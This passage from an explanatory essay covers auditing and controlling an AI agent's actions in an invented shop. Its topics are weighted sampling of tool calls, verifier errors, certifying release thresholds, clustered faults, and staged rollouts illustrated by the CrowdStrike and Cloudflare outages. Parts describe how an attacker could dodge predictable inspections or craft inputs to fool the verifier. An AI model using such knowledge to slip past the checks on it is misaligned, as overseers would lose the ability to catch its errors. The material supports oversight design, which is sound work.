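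*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the same weights in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model gets a reward for each answer that a checking program, the verifier, accepts. With these weights, people can audit only some of the accepted answers and still estimate how a change to the model would affect its chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. The estimate is right on average if every accepted answer has some chance of being audited and the auditors make no systematic errors. Weighting won't correct the error if inspectors consistently mistake one kind of wrong refund for a correct one.

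Low sampling rates also make the estimate unstable. In the table, one more familiar failure would raise the total by 1,000, while one more novel failure would raise it by only 50. For the most precise estimate of total loss, a standard result in survey statistics is to set each group's sampling rate in proportion to

L × √p,

where L is the loss from a failure and p is the failure rate, provided that failures are rare and inspections cost the same. Novel calls in the example fail 20 times as often as familiar ones, so they should have about 4.5 times the sampling rate, not 20 times. With the same number of inspections, that would mean sampling 0.74% of novel calls and 0.17% of familiar ones, and the standard error of the monthly total would fall from about 1,640 to 1,380. The 2% rate is still better for catching new faults early, so the operator has to decide how much precision to give up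 for that.

Concentrating the sample on calls that have failed before is riskier. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) compared sampling methods on artificial sets of 4,000 records, correcting each estimate for uneven sampling. In one deliberately difficult scenario, the true outcomes changed while the visible records stayed the same. With about 100 audits, sampling based on past errors had a typical error 15% larger than uniform sampling, and its 95% ranges contained the true value 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform sampling. The difference is modest, but it is a reason to keep part of the sample uniform, because a new fault may appear where there were none before.

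### A sample in every tier

If a tier has a sampling rate of zero, no weight can correct for it, because the results from the other tiers don't show how many failures it has. This matters most for calls that also skip the inline check, such as auto mode's file edits, since nobody will notice a mistake in the tier's definition.

Inspectors can find such mistakes sooner by checking whether each sampled call is in the right tier than by looking only for harm. In the earlier example, 5,000 irreversible calls a day are mislabelled as reversible, and about one of those is harmful. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, inspectors would see a harmful one about once in 1,000 days, but they would see about five mislabelled calls every day. An inspector who asks "Could we have undone this?" about each sampled call could discover the error on the first day.

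### Using samples to decide when to act

An operator can also use the results of checks to decide which proposed actions to let through. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a method for an organisation that runs its own specialised model and must keep the error rate of its released answers below a set limit. The method scores how doubtful each answer is, based on signs such as how often repeated attempts agree, and releases those that score below a threshold.

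The method tests 15 possible thresholds by placing bets. Each threshold has an account that starts at 1. Whenever the verifier grades an answer that the threshold would have released, the software multiplies the account by

1 − λ(w − α),

where α is the error budget, λ is the size of the bet, and w is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With a 40% budget and λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the account by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.7. If exactly 40% of answers are wrong, the account doesn't grow on average, since 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1. If fewer are wrong, it tends to grow.

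At the paper's usual settings, the software certifies a threshold when its account reaches 300. If a threshold is unsafe, its account has at most a 1 in 300 chance of ever reaching 300. The operator can therefore check the accounts after every answer without raising the chance of a false conclusion, as repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval would. The software uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing until it has certified one.

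The verifier has to grade the withheld answers too. Otherwise, evidence about looser thresholds never accumulates, and the software stays at the current one. This would be harder for a shop than for a mathematics tutor, because a withheld refund has no real effect to inspect. The shop would need a dry run or a person's judgement for those calls.

If checking every answer takes too much time, the software can check a random share and weight each result by the inverse of that share. Khosravi and Huo tested this on MATH-200, a set of mathematics problems, with a 40% error budget, 2,000 rounds per run and 20 runs per setting:

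| Rounds verified | Rounds before the first certification | Delay | Share of answers released | Errors among released answers | Runs with a violation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 70 | 1.0× | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 2.0× | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 4.5× | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 10.1× | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse of the share of calls checked, as theory predicts. It also explains most of the fall in released answers. When 10% of calls are checked, the software waits an extra 635 of the 2,000 rounds for its first certification, which accounts for 32 of the 46 percentage points. A longer run would reduce this effect. The rest of the fall comes from using stricter thresholds for longer, which also lowers the error rate.

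Violations can occur even though the average error rate stays well below 40% in every row, because a run can exceed the limit partway through and still end with a low error rate. In some experiments, Khosravi and Huo count any run whose error rate exceeds the budget at some point, while in others they count only runs that exceed a looser limit, which includes their theorem's allowance for chance. It is unclear from the MATH-200 table which method applies.

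If the violations were measured against the budget itself, they don't contradict the theorem, but an operator bound by contract to a 40% limit would have exceeded it in up to 6 of 20 runs. If they were measured against the looser limit, the theorem allows them in up to 20% of runs at the usual settings, or 4 of 20. Six is more than that, although chance alone would produce at least six about one time in five. The rise from one violation to six could also be partly chance. Either way, the results don't support checking only 10% of answers if the limit must hold at every moment.

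The experiment shows that random checks with inverse weights can work with a threshold that changes as evidence arrives, and roughly how much they slow the process. It is weaker evidence about tool calls, because software can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one in 59 microseconds, while a shop may not know for days whether a refund was right. The experiment also counts all errors equally, although a wrong refund to a new card does more harm than a wrong note on an order.

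The error budget is also far from what a shop would accept. The size of the bet depends on how far the error rate has been below the budget, and with a budget of 1 in 10,000 that distance can't exceed 0.0001. Under the paper's betting rule, certifying a threshold would take about 570 million checks even if every call were harmless, or nearly two years of checking all 855,000 familiar reversible calls each day. With the largest bet the rule places, it would take about 114,000 checks, so a shop would have to redesign the betting rule before using the method for rare harms.

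### Clustered faults and attackers

Harmful calls often come in clusters, such as the 2,000 wrong refunds after a recall. If software selects each call independently, clustering doesn't bias the estimate of how many harmful calls occurred that day. But clustering makes the estimate a poor forecast, because the next day may have no recall or a larger one.

Clustering also matters if inspectors review calls in batches. Ten calls from the same conversation are likely to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than ten separate calls. If each batch contains b calls and the correlation between them is ρ, then n inspected calls are worth about

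n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 855 inspections are worth about 155.

Sampling at a low rate can miss a whole cluster of faults. At 0.1%, a sample would contain about two of the 2,000 wrong refunds, and inspectors who recognise 80% of faults would miss the problem about one time in five. The software could raise the sampling rate for any kind of call whose volume suddenly rises. At 5%, the shop would catch the fault after about 25 wrong refunds, plus any that go through while it responds.

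Unlike ordinary faults, an attacker's calls use inputs chosen because they work, so the failure rate in past traffic is a poor guide to the next attack. If the shop checks a random 1% of calls and each check has an 80% chance of detecting fraud, a single fraudulent call has a 99.2% chance of escaping detection, and a series of 100 has about a 45% chance of escaping entirely. The shop must select calls at random and hide the selection from both customers and the agent, because anyone who knew that it inspected every thousandth call could avoid those calls.

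The operator can limit the attacker's gain by capping the value of each call. If the shop limits store credit to £20 per call and samples 1% of calls, an attacker gets an average of £2,500 before the first catch. Sampling 5% would reduce this to £500. Quick detection helps only if the shop then cancels the credit and blocks the method, because an attacker who loses one account may have many others.

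A customer planning fraud can also make many honest requests first, which may move them into a group with a lower sampling rate. Khosravi and Huo ran a related test by reordering benchmark questions, for example from easy to hard. Their method had no violations in 160 runs, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. Two methods that kept a fixed threshold set from earlier data had error rates as high as 31.8% in settings that allowed at most 20%. The test only reordered ordinary questions, so an attacker who designs inputs to fool the verifier could cause more errors.

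### Releasing a change in stages

An operator who changes the agent can limit the damage from a fault by giving the new version only part of the traffic at first. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this canarying and defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control.

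Staged release is a form of sampling in time, and it limits harm much better than sampling after a full release. Suppose the shop sends 1% of refunds through a new refund tool and inspects every one of those. This takes as many inspections as sending every refund through the new tool and inspecting 1%. But the refunds that nobody inspects still use the old tool, so if the new tool gets every refund wrong, an average of 1.25 wrong refunds run before the first catch instead of 125. A hundredth as many wrong refunds also run while the shop responds.

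How long each stage should last depends on the rarest fault the operator wants to detect. One percent of the invented service's traffic is 10,000 calls a day. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault that affects one call in 500 takes about 3.6 hours, and ruling out one that affects one in 10,000 takes three days. Comparing the canary with the control also takes time. If inspectors find six failures in the canary and two in an equal number of control calls, a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly three times in ten.

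On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million were affected, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The company's Falcon sensor, a program that monitors a computer for attacks, frequently receives data files with new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. The definition of one type of pattern listed 21, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

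A program called the Content Validator checked each new file against the definition before release. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor didn't supply the 21st, so the validator approved a file that used a missing input. When a computer's sensor tried to read that input, it read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. The shop's gates could fail in the same way if they checked refunds against a description of the payment tool that no longer matched the software.

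Earlier tests, including all 12 automated test cases, missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. The first patterns released to customers also used one. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor had no need to read the input. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July update partly because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator, and the success of four earlier patterns of this type. Those successes were no evidence about the 21st field, because the new pattern, though it looked like a familiar kind of update, was the first to require a specific value there.

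CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped these stages because the company treated them as configuration and wanted to respond to new threats quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Getting about 99% of sensors back online took until July 29.

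A staged rollout of the faulty file would have crashed fewer computers. The fault appeared the next time Windows notified the sensor of a common kind of event, so a small first group would probably have revealed it quickly. If that group had contained 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. No customer's computer would have crashed if the group had contained only CrowdStrike's own machines. The company has since started releasing these files to successive groups, waiting after each stage to collect data.

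Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar problem in late 2025. It released software in stages, but configuration changes could reach its whole network in seconds. Two such changes caused outages on November 18 and December 5. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. In 2026, it announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages, including making configuration changes safer.

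An agent's operator also makes many changes that look like configuration, such as a new instruction, a revised tool description or an added rule for a check. Any of these can change how the agent handles every call, so they need to go through the same release stages as new code. Unlike a crash, a silent failure won't show up in the error count, so the shop has to compare the canary's calls with outside records.

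Staged release also can't catch every fault. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, which leaves three quarters that they wouldn't prevent. A product recall reaches every version of the shop's agent at once, and a fault that occurs only at the end of the month may not appear in a three-day stage.

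Urgent changes are the hardest to stage. If the shop needs a new rule to stop a fraud in progress, waiting three days would let the fraud continue. The shop could still apply the rule to just 1% of calls for the first ten minutes. That covers about 70 calls, which is too few to detect a fault that affects one call in 500 but enough to detect a rule that wrongly blocks one in ten.
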